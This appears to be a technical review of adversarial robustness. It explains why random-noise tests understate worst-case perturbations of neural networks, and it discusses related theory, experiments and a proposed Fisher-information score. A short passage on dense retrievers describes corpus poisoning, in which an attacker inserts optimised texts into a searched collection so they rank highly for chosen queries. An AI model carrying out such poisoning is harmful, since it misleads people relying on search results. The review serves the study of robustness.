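# Sensitive Directions in Neural Networks and the Limits of Random Robustness Tests

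## Perturbations, directions and robustness tests

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. Its output may barely change when the input changes slightly at random, but change sharply when the input moves a short distance in one particular direction. This is called a sensitive direction, and a test that only adds random noise will usually miss it.

The problem goes back to work on image classifiers. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested a common assumption in computer vision, that a network which labels a picture correctly will also correctly label any picture that looks almost the same. For a given picture and a wrong label, they used optimisation to search for the smallest change to the pixels that would make the network output that label. They found one for every picture they tried, and the changes were hard to see.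 They named the altered pictures adversarial examples.

Szegedy and colleagues compared chosen changes with random noise on networks that classify handwritten digits, using images of 784 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1. One small network misclassified 2% of the unaltered test images. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.06 per pixel raised the error to 2.2%, while chosen changes of about the same size, 0.062 per pixel on average, raised it to 100%. The search continued until each image was misclassified, so the 100% was guaranteed, and the finding is how small the changes were. The contrast was greater in two other comparisons, on training images that the networks had classified without error. Noise of 0.3 per pixel produced errors on 5% and 4.3% of the images, while chosen changes about one fifth as large, around 0.06 per pixel, produced errors on all of them. Szegedy and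 colleagues also found adversarial examples for photographs, but they compared them with noise only for the digits.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (Szegedy et al., 2013) describes adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image is unlikely to hit, and leaves open how often they occur. Whether a failure exists is a separate question from how often it occurs, and we need some terms to distinguish the two.

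### Inputs, lengths and slopes

An image of 784 pixels is a list of 784 numbers, or a point in a space of d dimensions, where d = 784. A digit classifier takes this point and returns ten scores, one per digit, and its answer is the digit with the highest score. The network computes these scores in layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called its activations. One can treat the activations at any layer as the input to the remaining layers, so the definitions below also apply there, with d as the number of activations.

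A perturbation is a vector added to an input, an activation or an embedding (defined below). Its size depends on the norm, which is a rule for measuring length. The Euclidean norm is ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The maximum norm is the largest absolute value of any entry. The two norms can rank the same pair of changes in opposite order. Brightening all 784 pixels by 0.06 gives a maximum norm of 0.06 and a Euclidean norm of 0.06 × √784 = 1.68, whereas turning one pixel from black to white gives 1 in both norms. In this report, r is the Euclidean length of a perturbation unless another norm is named. The digit results above give size per pixel, which is the Euclidean length divided by 28, so a chosen change of 0.062 per pixel has a length of about 1.7.

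Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a practical reason to measure image perturbations with the maximum norm. Digital images often store each pixel in 8 bits, which discards differences below 1/255 of the range. A classifier should therefore not react to a change smaller than that at every pixel. This argument depends on the image format, and activations inside a network have no such natural cut-off.

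The other concept needed here is slope. The two input numbers can be pictured as a position on a map, east and north, and the output as the height of the ground there. The ground is level from east to west and climbs steeply to the north. The gradient is an arrow on the map that points straight uphill, and its length is the steepness. In a network with d inputs, the gradient of one output score has d entries, each the rate at which the score rises as one input rises. Backpropagation, the procedure already used in training, computes all d entries in one backward pass.

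The slope of a hill in any direction a walker takes is called the directional derivative. It is the dot product of the gradient with a vector of length one in that direction. (A dot product multiplies matching entries of two vectors and adds the results.) If the steepest way up is due north, the slope is zero due east, about 71% of the full steepness to the north-east, and the full steepness due north.

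Most networks have several outputs, each with its own gradient. The Jacobian is the matrix that stacks these gradients, one row per output. Multiplying it by a small perturbation gives approximately the change in every output. The Jacobian stretches perturbations more in some directions than in others, and its singular values are the stretch factors along a set of mutually perpendicular directions. The largest singular value, called the spectral norm, is the greatest rate of change in any direction.

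A decision boundary is the set of inputs at which a classifier or a ranking changes its answer. For the digit classifier, it consists of the points where two digits tie for the highest score. An input near the boundary can cross it after a small change in one direction but never reach it in another. The letter ε stands for the distance from an input to the nearest changed decision. This distance is related to the size of the gradient but is a different quantity. Even where the gradient is large, small perturbations won't change the answer if the boundary is far away, but they can where the gradient is small and the boundary is very close. The gradient also describes only how the score changes right around the input, and that rate may fall or rise farther away.

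The hillside analogy is misleading in one respect. On a real hillside, a step in a random direction nearly always changes the walker's height. If the hillside had hundreds of level directions and only one steep one, a random step would go almost entirely into the level ones. The steepest slope exceeds the slope in a typical random direction by a factor that grows with the square root of d.

### Random directions and worst cases

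A random-direction test adds perturbations of a fixed length r in random directions and records how the output changes. *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?* (Rossolini, 2026) describes the usual method, which is to draw an independent Gaussian number for every coordinate and then rescale the vector to length r. Gaussian noise with equal variance in every coordinate is isotropic, meaning that it favours no direction, so the perturbed points spread evenly over a sphere around the input. Many experiments add the noise without rescaling it, as Szegedy and colleagues did, so its length varies somewhat from draw to draw.

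A tester can also fix the failure rate and measure the perturbation length that produces it. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, measured robustness to random noise as the radius of the largest sphere around an input on which randomly drawn points keep their label with high probability. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (2018) allows any distribution of directions and measures how far the noise must be scaled before the label changes with a set probability. Random noise therefore need not be isotropic, and a test result means little unless one knows which distribution the tester drew from.

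The worst-case perturbation within length r is the perturbation no longer than r that changes the output most. For a classifier, this usually means the one that most increases the loss, the penalty that training attaches to wrong answers. A perturbation found by searching for the worst case is also called adversarial. The search can either fix the permitted length and look for the greatest harm, or fix the harm (a wrong label) and look for the shortest perturbation that causes it, as the 2013 work did. The shortest one has length ε, so some perturbation within length r changes the decision if r is greater than ε, and none does if r is smaller. In practice, the second kind of search gives only an upper limit on ε, because it may miss a shorter perturbation. Many of the original papers write ε for the permitted length, which is r here.

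### Three questions a test can ask

Write f(x) for the network's output at an input x, and δ for a perturbation. People who say that a network is robust near x may have any of these questions in mind:

- How much does the output change on average? The answer is the mean of ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ over random δ of length r, in whatever units the output has.
- How often does the network fail? The answer is the probability that a random δ changes the decision.
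- Does any failure exist within distance r? The answer is yes or no, and it is yes if even one perturbation of length r or less changes the decision.

Measuring the average change, measuring the failure rate and checking whether any failure exists can lead to very different conclusions, as some invented cases show. If noise lowers a classifier's probability for the correct label from 0.99 to 0.7 on every draw, the average change is large but the failure rate is zero. For another image, the correct one of two labels might have a probability of 0.51, which noise raises or lowers by 0.02 with equal chance. The average change is then tiny, but half the draws flip the answer. If one direction in a million leads across the boundary, it barely affects the average and the failure rate is 0.000001, but a failure exists.

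Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) made the failure rate a robustness measure in its own right in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*. They count a failure when the highest score among the wrong labels equals or exceeds the score of the right label, and they measure the probability of failure under a chosen distribution of inputs. Later papers often report the complement of this probability. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, define probabilistic robustness as the chance that a random perturbation does not fool the classifier, and compare it with the search for a worst case within a perturbation budget. They also connect the noise to the norm, since making perturbations exponentially less likely as their squared Euclidean length grows produces a Gaussian distribution.

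The failure rate is more informative than a yes-or-no answer about whether any failure exists. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) notes that the yes-or-no answer shows only whether the probability of a consistent answer is below one, not how far below. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) makes the same point about the failure probability, which is zero if there is no adversarial example to draw and otherwise measures the chance of drawing one. Both statements concern the true probability. A tester with a finite sample has only an estimate, and an estimate of zero is compatible with a true value slightly above zero. The distribution also has to cover the whole region in question, because draws of length exactly r cannot land on a failure that lies closer in.

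Researchers disagree about which question is more worth answering. Webb and colleagues argue for measuring the failure rate, using the example of a network that classifies objects in a self-driving vehicle's path. Training such a network never to err is unlikely to succeed, so a search for counterexamples will almost certainly find some, but the manufacturer won't learn from them how large the risk is. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, also treat the failure rate as the more practical measure, because many applications only need to keep the risk below an acceptable threshold.

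That case is persuasive as long as nobody is choosing the perturbations. A failure rate applies to the distribution the perturbations were sampled from, and an attacker does not draw from that distribution. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, rightly distinguish perturbations that don't depend on the classifier (fog, motion blur, JPEG compression) from those tailored to it. For tailored perturbations, the relevant question is whether any failure exists, because an attacker needs only one. Conversely, Rossolini points out that a successful attack shows that one direction leads to an error, but does not establish that random perturbations of the same length are likely to cause one.

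### How a dense retriever scores documents

The same vocabulary applies to search. Older search methods score a document largely by the words it shares with the query, while a dense retriever compares vectors. An encoder, now often a large language model, separately converts the query and each document into an embedding, a list of k numbers that represents the whole text. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps as follows.

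The encoder computes a vector for every token (a word or a piece of one). A pooling step then reduces these to a single vector, the embedding, either by averaging them or, in many retrievers built on language models, by keeping only the last token's vector. The retriever scores each document by the dot product of its embedding with the query's, or by their cosine similarity, which is the dot product divided by the lengths of both vectors and so depends only on the angle between them. It then ranks the documents by score. The operator computes the document embeddings in advance and stores them in an index, so a new query requires only one run of the encoder plus the comparisons.

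In document ranking, the decision is the order of the documents, or which ones make the top ten, rather than a label. A decision boundary lies wherever two documents have equal scores. Scores can therefore change a lot without changing the list, but a very small change can reorder two documents whose scores were nearly equal.

A perturbation can enter such a system in two places. One is the embedding, where one can add a vector of length r to the k numbers that represent a query or a document and observe how the ranking changes. Norms, directions and random-direction tests apply directly, with k in place of d. The weakness is that the perturbed vector may not be the embedding of any text that a person could write.

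The text itself can also be perturbed. It changes in whole steps, such as a letter or a word, and the encoder determines how far each step moves the embedding. Changes to queries are often accidental, and Li and colleagues list misspelling, reordering, synonyms and paraphrase among them. Changes on the document side can be deliberate. In corpus poisoning, an attacker inserts texts into the searched collection, without changing the model, so that they rank highly for chosen queries, and may optimise their wording for that purpose. Because an inserted passage is new text rather than a small change to an existing document, no length r limits it, and its embedding can lie anywhere the encoder can place a text.

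## Why a random direction usually misses the steepest one

In a space with many dimensions, almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to any given direction, including the steepest one. The effect is easy to calculate for a network with a single output.

Let g be the gradient of the output at the input x. A small perturbation of length r along a unit vector u changes the output by about r times the dot product g · u, which is the directional derivative along u. Now draw u at random, with no direction favoured. Rotating the coordinate axes does not affect the odds, so one can turn them until the first axis points along g. The slope along u is then ‖g‖ times the first coordinate of u. The squares of all d coordinates add up to 1, because u has length one, and by symmetry they have the same average, which must be 1/d. The mean squared slope is therefore ‖g‖²/d, and taking the square root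 gives

root-mean-square slope in a random direction = ‖g‖ / √d.

The slopes must be squared before averaging because u and −u are equally likely and have opposite slopes, so the plain average is zero. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) get the same 1/√d in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* by computing the variance of the dot product between a random unit vector and a fixed one.

Suppose the gradient has length 10, the input has 10,000 dimensions, and the perturbation has length 0.1. Along the gradient, the output changes by 10 × 0.1 = 1.0. In a random direction, the typical slope is 10/√10,000 = 0.1, so the output typically changes by 0.01.

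Drawing more random directions helps very little. In high dimensions their slopes are nearly normally distributed, so about 95% of the changes in this example are smaller than 0.02, and the largest change in a million draws would be about 0.05. The chance that a single draw produces even half of the worst-case change is at most 2exp(−d/8), which is below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰ for d = 10,000.

The factor of √d is the same for every single-output network, provided the gradient is not zero and the step is short enough that the output changes almost linearly. It therefore shows how far a random test can understate the worst case, but not whether the worst case is bad. A network whose gradient has length 0.001 would not count as fragile, even though, when d = 10,000, that gradient is 100 times the typical slope in a random direction.

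### Several outputs and the stable rank

With several outputs, the Jacobian J takes the place of the gradient. Call its singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from largest to smallest. A short step of length r along the first singular direction changes the list of outputs by σ₁r, a step along the second changes it by σ₂r, and these changes are perpendicular to each other, so their squares add. A random unit vector has a component along each singular direction, and the square of each component again averages 1/d. Per unit of length, then:

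- mean squared change in a random direction = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / d
- largest squared change in any direction = σ₁²

The worst change is √(d/s) times the typical one, where s is the stable rank. The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. It is 1 if a single direction carries all the sensitivity, and d if all directions are equally sensitive. A network with one output always has a stable rank of 1, so its worst change is √d times the typical one.

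A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values. For that d, the ratio varies as follows:

| Stable rank | Worst change ÷ typical change |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55 |
| 10 | 18 |
| 768 | 2 |
| 3,072 | 1 |

If a tester measures the typical change and doubles it for safety, the result covers the worst case for small steps when the stable rank is 768. Doubling is not enough when the stable rank is 1, because the worst case is then almost 28 times the typical change.

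The stable rank cannot exceed the number of outputs, since a Jacobian has at most that many nonzero singular values. A classifier with ten scores and 3,072 inputs therefore has a ratio of at least 17.5, however it was trained. With the same number of inputs, a ratio as low as 2 would require at least 768 outputs, which an embedding may have. A random test therefore gives a range for the worst case, even without the Jacobian. If random steps typically change the ten scores by 0.01, the worst step of the same length changes them by between 0.175 and 0.55, provided the network is nearly linear over that distance.

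A network with a high stable rank can still have one direction that is much steeper than the rest. For example, suppose a network has 3,072 inputs and 3,072 outputs, and its singular values all equal 1 except for one that equals 10. Its stable rank is about 32, so the worst change is almost ten times the typical one. But the steep direction raises the typical change by only 1.6%, so a tester looking at the average would have no reason to suspect it exists.

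### Two hard cases

A random test is adequate for a map that multiplies its input by 10. Every perturbation of length r changes the output by exactly 10r, so a single random draw measures the worst case. The map is very sensitive, but equally so in every direction, and its stable rank equals d.

Testing a random direction stops being adequate once a decision depends on the output. If the decision is whether the first output exceeds the second, it depends only on their difference. That difference is a single output with a single gradient, so the full factor of √d between a random direction and the steepest one returns. The stable rank therefore has to be computed for the quantity that determines the decision. For a classifier, that is usually the gap between two scores, and how far the whole list of scores moves can be a poor substitute.

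The second case is a narrow spike. Suppose the output is zero everywhere except in a ball of radius 0.01, centred at a distance of 0.1 from the input x, and rises to 1 at the centre of that ball. Some perturbation of length 0.1 then changes the output by 1. But the gradient and every singular value of the Jacobian are zero at x, so an analysis of the slopes there gives a perfect robustness score, and a search that follows the gradient uphill from x cannot move. A random test with r = 0.1 draws its points from the right sphere, but the spike covers less than one part in 10⁹⁹ of that sphere even with only 100 dimensions.

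Both tests miss the spike even with well-chosen settings. The gradient describes the function in the immediate surroundings of x, and random draws describe it over most of the sphere, but the spike lies outside both regions. Ruling it out requires a limit on how steep the function can be anywhere within the permitted distance.

Some trained networks have a milder version of this problem. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021), recall that training on adversarial examples can produce networks that largely resist an attack of one gradient step but fail against attacks that take several steps and recompute the gradient each time. In those networks the slope at the input is not zero, unlike in the spike, but it is a poor guide to how the output changes a short distance away.

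### Why steep directions exist

The ratio √(d/s) only compares slopes, so it doesn't explain why the steepest one would be large enough to change an answer. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that the cause is that networks are too close to linear, and the simplest linear function shows how this would work.

Let f(x) = w · x, where the weights w point in a random direction, and let the sign of f be the decision. The value of f is a dot product with a random direction, so by the calculation above it is typically only about ‖w‖‖x‖/√d. The slope along the gradient is ‖w‖, so moving x by about ‖x‖/√d along the gradient if f is negative, or against it if f is positive, brings f to zero. Moving slightly further flips the decision. With 10,000 dimensions, that distance is about 1% of the length of the input. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU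 Networks* (2021), start from this observation, which they credit to earlier work by Daniely and Schacham, and ask when a network with several layers behaves the same way.

Bubeck and colleagues had already proved that, in two-layer networks with Gaussian random weights, one step along the gradient flips the sign of the output with high probability. For inputs of length √d, the length of that step does not grow with d. This is because the output stays below a constant, the gradient is longer than some constant, and the gradient hardly changes over distances much shorter than √d. The proof allows the hidden layer to be far wider than the input, as long as the number of neurons grows more slowly than exponentially in d.

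Bartlett and colleagues extended the result to networks with any fixed number of layers that use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The perturbation is again of order 1/√d relative to the input, although the constants get worse with each layer. They also found that if the depth grows as a large enough power of d, a random network computes almost the same output for every input, so it has no adversarial examples but is useless as a classifier.

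These theorems left open whether extremely wide networks might be safer. Montanari and Wu (2023), in *Adversarial examples in random neural networks with general activations*, proved that they are not. Their proof has no upper limit on the width and covers a much larger class of activation functions. Earlier proofs had shown that the network is nearly linear in every direction around the input, but Montanari and Wu only needed it to be nearly linear along the gradient, the direction the attack uses. They note one exception, in which the inputs are so small that no neuron reaches the threshold at which it responds, so the output is flat in all directions.

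All of these results concern networks with random weights, which is how networks start before training. They show that steep directions can exist without bad data or a flawed training procedure. They don't establish whether those directions remain after training, which Bartlett and colleagues list as an open question.

The evidence for trained networks is experimental. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) looked for directions in image space that affect a trained classifier's scores in the same way across many images. They measured how strongly each class's decision boundary curves in different directions, averaged over the images, and then moved images along the most curved and the flattest directions. Moving along a strongly curved direction raised or lowered the score of one class for almost every image. In one network, adding a faint diamond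 pattern to a picture of a deer changed the answer to "frog", and the same pattern worked on other pictures. Moving images along the flattest directions had no effect over a wide range of distances.

Jetley and colleagues then kept only the components of the images along a fairly small number of strongly curved directions, and the networks often classified about as well as before. When they kept the same number of flat directions instead, accuracy was far lower. Adversarial perturbations from several attack methods lay largely in the directions that supported accuracy, and an attack confined to the less useful directions needed much longer perturbations. So the networks were most vulnerable along the directions they used for classification.

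This also explains why such networks do well in random tests. A good image classifier should ignore most of the ways in which an image's 3,072 numbers can vary, and a network that does so has few steep directions and a low stable rank. Random noise mostly changes the image in ways the network has learned to ignore, so it has little effect on the output.

Removing the sensitive directions should therefore reduce accuracy. Jetley and colleagues tested this by shrinking images from 227 to 100 pixels per side and enlarging them again before AlexNet, an early image network, classified them. Accuracy on 2,000 test images fell from 57.75% to 48.10%. Perturbations computed for the original network, which had fooled it every time, now succeeded on 41.65% of the images. When the perturbations were made ten times longer, they succeeded on 88.30%, although they were still only about 1.5% as long as the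 images. Much of the apparent gain in robustness was therefore a modest increase in the perturbation length an attacker needs. The experiment removed directions from networks that were already trained, so it does not show whether a different training method could produce a network that uses the same information more safely.

Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024) object in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility* to explanations that rely on the gap between average and worst-case perturbations. They argue that almost every classifier has such a gap, including a theoretically optimal one, so it cannot be what makes neural networks fragile. Their main example has d random points in d dimensions, each with its own label. Any two points are at least about √(2d) apart, so a classifier that picks the nearest point withstands every perturbation shorter than half that distance. But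 a linear network that outputs exactly 1 for each point's correct label and 0 for all others can be made to fail by a perturbation whose length does not grow with d.

For d = 10,000, the nearest-point classifier withstands every perturbation up to a length of about 71, while the network can fail at a length of order 1. Both tolerate random perturbations roughly √d times longer than the shortest one that causes failure. They therefore differ greatly in fragility despite having the same ratio, which supports the objection.

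Gao and colleagues attribute the difference to what they call feature compression. To output zero at all the other points, the network has to discard everything a point shares with them. This leaves a single component with a length of order 1, out of a total length of about √d, and an attacker only needs to change that component. The nearest-point classifier instead uses all d components.

However, the example depends heavily on requiring the wrong labels to score exactly 0. A linear network can also implement the nearest-point rule by scoring each label with the dot product of the input and that label's point, minus half the point's squared length. So the fragility comes from how the network fits the data, not from linearity or the number of dimensions. Gao and colleagues defend the requirement by arguing that an accurate classifier must score the right label highest, but it can do that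 without scoring the right label exactly 1 and the others exactly 0.

*Feature Compression May Be the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a two-page version at the AAAI conference with a more cautious title, reports a test on linear networks with 12 inputs. The theory applies only to networks that meet an alignment condition. For these, it predicts how long an attack must be, as a fraction of the length that would be needed if the network used the best direction. Nine of ten trained networks met the condition, and their measured fractions were within 0.05 of the predictions, with values between about 0.17 and 0.60. In the tenth, which did not meet it, the prediction was 0.07 and the measurement was 0.78. This is good support for the mathematics in a very small setting. The abstract also reports matching results for networks trained on digits and photographs.

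Jetley and colleagues and Gao and colleagues agree that networks base their decisions on few directions, but they differ in what they expect from a remedy. If the sensitive directions are the only useful ones, suppressing them must reduce accuracy, as it did for AlexNet. If the data contain other useful directions that the network has discarded, a network that used them could be both accurate and harder to fool. Gao and colleagues prove that such directions exist in their constructed data, but it is still not known whether they exist in photographs or text.

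### Scoring a network by its steepest direction

If random tests understate the worst case, one could measure and report the steepest slope instead. Zhang and colleagues proposed such a score in June 2026, based on the Fisher information matrix, F. To compute F for a classifier that assigns a probability to each label, one takes the gradient of each label's log-probability with respect to the input, multiplies it by its own transpose to form a matrix, and averages these matrices, weighting each by its label's probability.

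For a small perturbation δ, half of δᵀFδ approximately equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new probabilities, a standard measure of how much a distribution has changed. The largest eigenvalue of F (its spectral norm) therefore determines the greatest change that a small perturbation of a given length can cause. The proposed score is the average of this eigenvalue over a set of images, and lower is better. Because the rank of F cannot exceed the number of labels, one can compute the eigenvalue without storing the full d × d matrix.

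The mathematics is sound for small perturbations. Whether the score predicts the success of real attacks is a separate matter, and the evidence is thin. The main comparison covers four networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images with ten labels, and two standard attack algorithms, CW and PGD:

| Network | Fisher score | Fooled by CW | Fooled by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 2.18 | 54.55% | 94.81% |
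| ResNet18 | 0.77 | 22.97% | 89.19% |
| ViT-B-16 | 0.61 | 39.39% | 96.97% |
| VGG16 | 0.09 | 14.29% | 55.95% |

The score correctly ranks VGG16 as the hardest network to fool. It ranks ViT-B-16 second, but PGD fooled that network more often than any other. Zhang and colleagues also derived an expected ranking from the four architectures alone, which placed VGG16 second from the bottom.

Two further comparisons raise more serious doubts about the score. After ResNet18 was trained to resist CW, its score fell by 66% and CW's success rate fell from 94% to 30%, but PGD still succeeded on 87% of the images. Zhang and colleagues set the PGD results aside because training and testing used different attacks. Yet they present the score as independent of any particular attack, so it should also cover attacks that weren't used in training. ResNet18's score was also higher on medical images (5.95) than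 on ImageNet photographs (1.11), which suggests that the medical images were easier to attack, but CW succeeded on only 37% of them, compared with 95% of the photographs.

The score also depends on how confident the network is. For example, if a two-label classifier has a score difference of 1 at some input, and the gradient of that difference has length 1 there, the largest eigenvalue of F is about 0.197. Multiplying all the scores by 10 changes no decision on any input, so an attacker needs exactly the same perturbations as before. But the probabilities are now close to 0 and 1, and the eigenvalue drops to about 0.0045, which makes the network appear 43 times more robust. Zhang and colleagues count sensitivity to confidence as an advantage. It is one for measuring changes in probabilities, but it can mislead when the score is used to measure how easily an attacker can change the answer.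 They recommend the score as a diagnostic to use alongside attacks, not as a replacement for them, and the results support no stronger use.

Zhang and colleagues also clearly demonstrate the √d problem. When a network's gradients are not available, they estimate the largest eigenvalue by trying random directions and keeping the highest value. On the medical images this gave 0.0056, while the calculation from gradients gave 5.95, about a thousand times more. On CIFAR-100, a similar set of images with 100 labels, the estimates were 0.0032 and 0.73, a factor of about 230. An eigenvalue of F measures a squared slope, so an average draw is expected to fall short by a factor of d divided by the stable rank, without the square root. For images with 3,072 values this factor can be as large as 3,072, and keeping the highest of many draws reduces it.

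Zhang and colleagues regard the gradient and random methods as consistent because both give a higher value for the medical images than for CIFAR-100. With two datasets, the methods would agree on the order half the time by chance. The value for the medical images is about eight times that for CIFAR-100 with the gradient method, but less than twice with the random method.

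## How far the nearest changed decision is

A steep slope means that an output changes quickly, but an attacker also needs to know how far the input must move before the decision changes. This distance, ε, is easiest to study when the decision boundary is flat, as it is for a linear classifier with two labels. The shortest path from the input to a flat boundary runs along the normal, the direction perpendicular to the boundary. A path at an angle θ to the normal gets closer to the boundary by only cos θ for each unit of length, so

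distance along a direction at angle θ = ε / |cos θ|.

The absolute value covers directions that point away from the boundary, because following them backwards leads to it. At 60 degrees the distance is 2ε, and it grows without limit as the path becomes parallel to the boundary.

For a random direction, cos θ is typically about 1/√d, so the distance to the boundary is typically about √d·ε. For a small colour image with 3,072 values, that is about 55ε. The distance varies widely between directions. Half of all random directions, followed forwards or backwards, reach the boundary within 82ε, and one in ten reaches it within 34ε.

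Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard proved the √d law for linear classifiers in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*. They compared the average ε over the inputs with the average radius at which a fraction p of random points change label. For p below 1/12, the ratio of the radius to ε lies between √d/√(2 ln(2/p)) and √d/√(1 − 12p). If p is 1%, the ratio is between 0.31√d and 1.07√d. The actual ratio for a flat boundary in many dimensions is about 0.43√d, because a normally distributed number exceeds its mean by more than 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time, and 1/2.33 is 0.43.

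Their measurements match this value closely. After scaling every image to length 1, they trained a linear support vector machine, a classifier fitted to leave a wide gap between two classes, to tell handwritten fours from fives. The average ε was 0.08, and the average radius for 1% failures was 0.97, which is 12 times as long. For images of 784 pixels, 0.43√d is also 12. Two classifiers with curved boundaries, based on polynomials of degree two and three, had ratios of 11.3 and 10.5. An ε of 0.08 is small for this task, since the average distance from an image to the nearest image of the other digit was 0.72.

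### Curved boundaries and partly random perturbations

Neural networks usually have curved decision boundaries, and an attacker may be able to choose among some directions but not all. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) extended the √d law to both cases in *Robustness of classifiers*. They drew m random directions and searched the m-dimensional subspace that these directions span for the shortest perturbation that changes the label, which they called semi-random noise. This is a random direction when m = 1 and the unrestricted worst case when m = d.

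When the boundary is flat, the best direction in the subspace is the part of the normal that lies within it. On average, the subspace contains a fraction m/d of the normal's squared length, so cos θ is about √(m/d), and

shortest distance within the subspace ≈ √(d/m)·ε.

If m is 1% of d, the distance is 10ε. For an image with 3,072 values, an attacker who can combine 31 random directions needs a perturbation about 10 times as long as the worst-case one, compared with about 55 times for a single random direction.

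For curved boundaries, Fawzi and colleagues need a limit on the curvature. At each point of the boundary they take the largest ball that touches it there while staying on one side, choosing whichever side has the smaller ball. They then take R, the smallest such radius anywhere on the boundary. A flat boundary has an infinite R. If ε/R is at most 0.2·m/d, the shortest distance in the subspace lies between 0.875 and 1.45 times √(d/m)·ε with high probability. (Both statements involve further constants, which are close to 1 when m is large but make the result much weaker when m = 1.)

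For a single random direction, R must be at least 5d times ε. This requirement grows with d instead of √d because a random path travels about √d·ε sideways before it reaches a flat boundary. Over a sideways distance L, a sphere of radius R bends away from its tangent plane by about L²/(2R). With L = √d·ε, the bend is about dε²/(2R), which is small compared with ε only if R is much larger than dε/2. For an image with 3,072 values, dε/2 is about 1,500ε.

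Fawzi and colleagues tested the √(d/m) law on four image networks, using 1,000 images for each. When m was a quarter of d, the measured distance averaged between 1.00 and 1.01 times the prediction. When m was d/100, the smallest subspace they report, it averaged between 1.04 and 1.10 times the prediction. Single images varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.34 for the digit classifier. The law therefore works well out to about ten times the distance to the nearest changed decision.

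The evidence for single random directions is less direct. Fawzi and colleagues drew two-dimensional cross-sections of the boundaries and found them nearly flat, except at the corners where the boundaries of different label pairs meet. The curvature in these cross-sections was low enough to meet the theorem's condition for m as small as d/1,000, but they acknowledge that the theorem requires a different quantity.

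Another experiment replaced the random directions with images of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" in various positions and sizes. The subspace had about one dimension for every 228 in the image, so the law predicts a distance of about 15ε. A combination of these words changed the network's answer to "pineapple", and the altered picture looked the same as the original. So even a subspace that is neither random nor designed with the network in mind can contain a short perturbation that changes the answer.

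### From distance to failure rate

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, calculated how often random noise crosses a flat boundary. They draw points uniformly from a ball of radius r around the input, where r is at least ε. In many dimensions almost all of these points lie close to the surface of the ball, so this is nearly the same as using noise of length r. They proved that

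probability that one draw changes the decision ≤ ½(1 − ε²/r²)^(d/2).

In their notation, this bound is ½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2), where δ is the radius and n is the dimension. The points beyond the boundary form a cap of the ball, which fits inside half of a smaller ball centred on the nearest boundary point, with radius √(δ² − ε²). Volume grows as the nth power of the radius, so a slightly smaller radius means a far smaller volume when n is large. With only 100 dimensions and noise twice as long as ε, the probability is already below 3 in ten million.

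Sutton and colleagues also showed that this can happen at almost every input of an accurate classifier. In their model, the points of each class are spread evenly through a ball of radius 1. The centres of the two balls are 2ε apart, and the classifier separates the classes with a flat boundary halfway between the centres. In many dimensions, most of a ball's volume lies close to any given plane through its centre, so almost every point is on the correct side of the boundary and about ε from it, even when ε is much smaller than 1.

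With ε = 0.05 and 10,000 dimensions, about 95% of the points lie between 0.03 and 0.07 from the boundary, and the classifier makes fewer than two errors per million unaltered points. A perturbation of length 0.07 along the normal changes the answer for nearly all points. Noise of length 0.5 almost never does, because it typically moves a point by only 0.005 along the normal. The classifier is fragile because its inputs are close to the boundary; as Sutton and colleagues point out, no steep slope is involved.

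The same model explains why one perturbation can fool a classifier on many inputs. If a perturbation pushes one point past the boundary by a fixed margin, it also pushes another point of the same class across the boundary with a probability that approaches 1 as the dimension grows.

### Measurements on image classifiers

Sutton and colleagues ran their main experiments on CIFAR-10 (small colour images), Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing) and a set of German traffic signs. They trained a separate convolutional network for each pair of classes, such as aeroplanes and cats, so each network had only two possible answers.

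They attacked every correctly classified image by computing the gradient of the loss once, at the original image, and trying 256 step lengths between 0 and 5 along it, with pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1. The shortest step that changed the network's answer was their estimate of ε. For each image where the attack succeeded, they then tested 2,000 random perturbations drawn from balls with radii of 1, 2, 5 and 10 times that estimate. An image counted as failed if even one of the 2,000 changed the answer.

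They also tested two pretrained networks, ResNet50 and VGG19, on 20,480 ImageNet photographs, counting any change among the 1,000 labels as a failure. The table below gives the results for test images. Results for the first three datasets are medians over the class pairs, and the last three columns are percentages of the images that the attack had fooled.

| Dataset | Fooled by the attack | Failed with noise 2× as long | 5× as long | 10× as long |
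|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.96% | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| Fashion MNIST | 53.01% | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| Traffic signs | 77.00% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.07% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 94.2% | almost none | almost none | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 97.07% | almost none | almost none | 1.4% |

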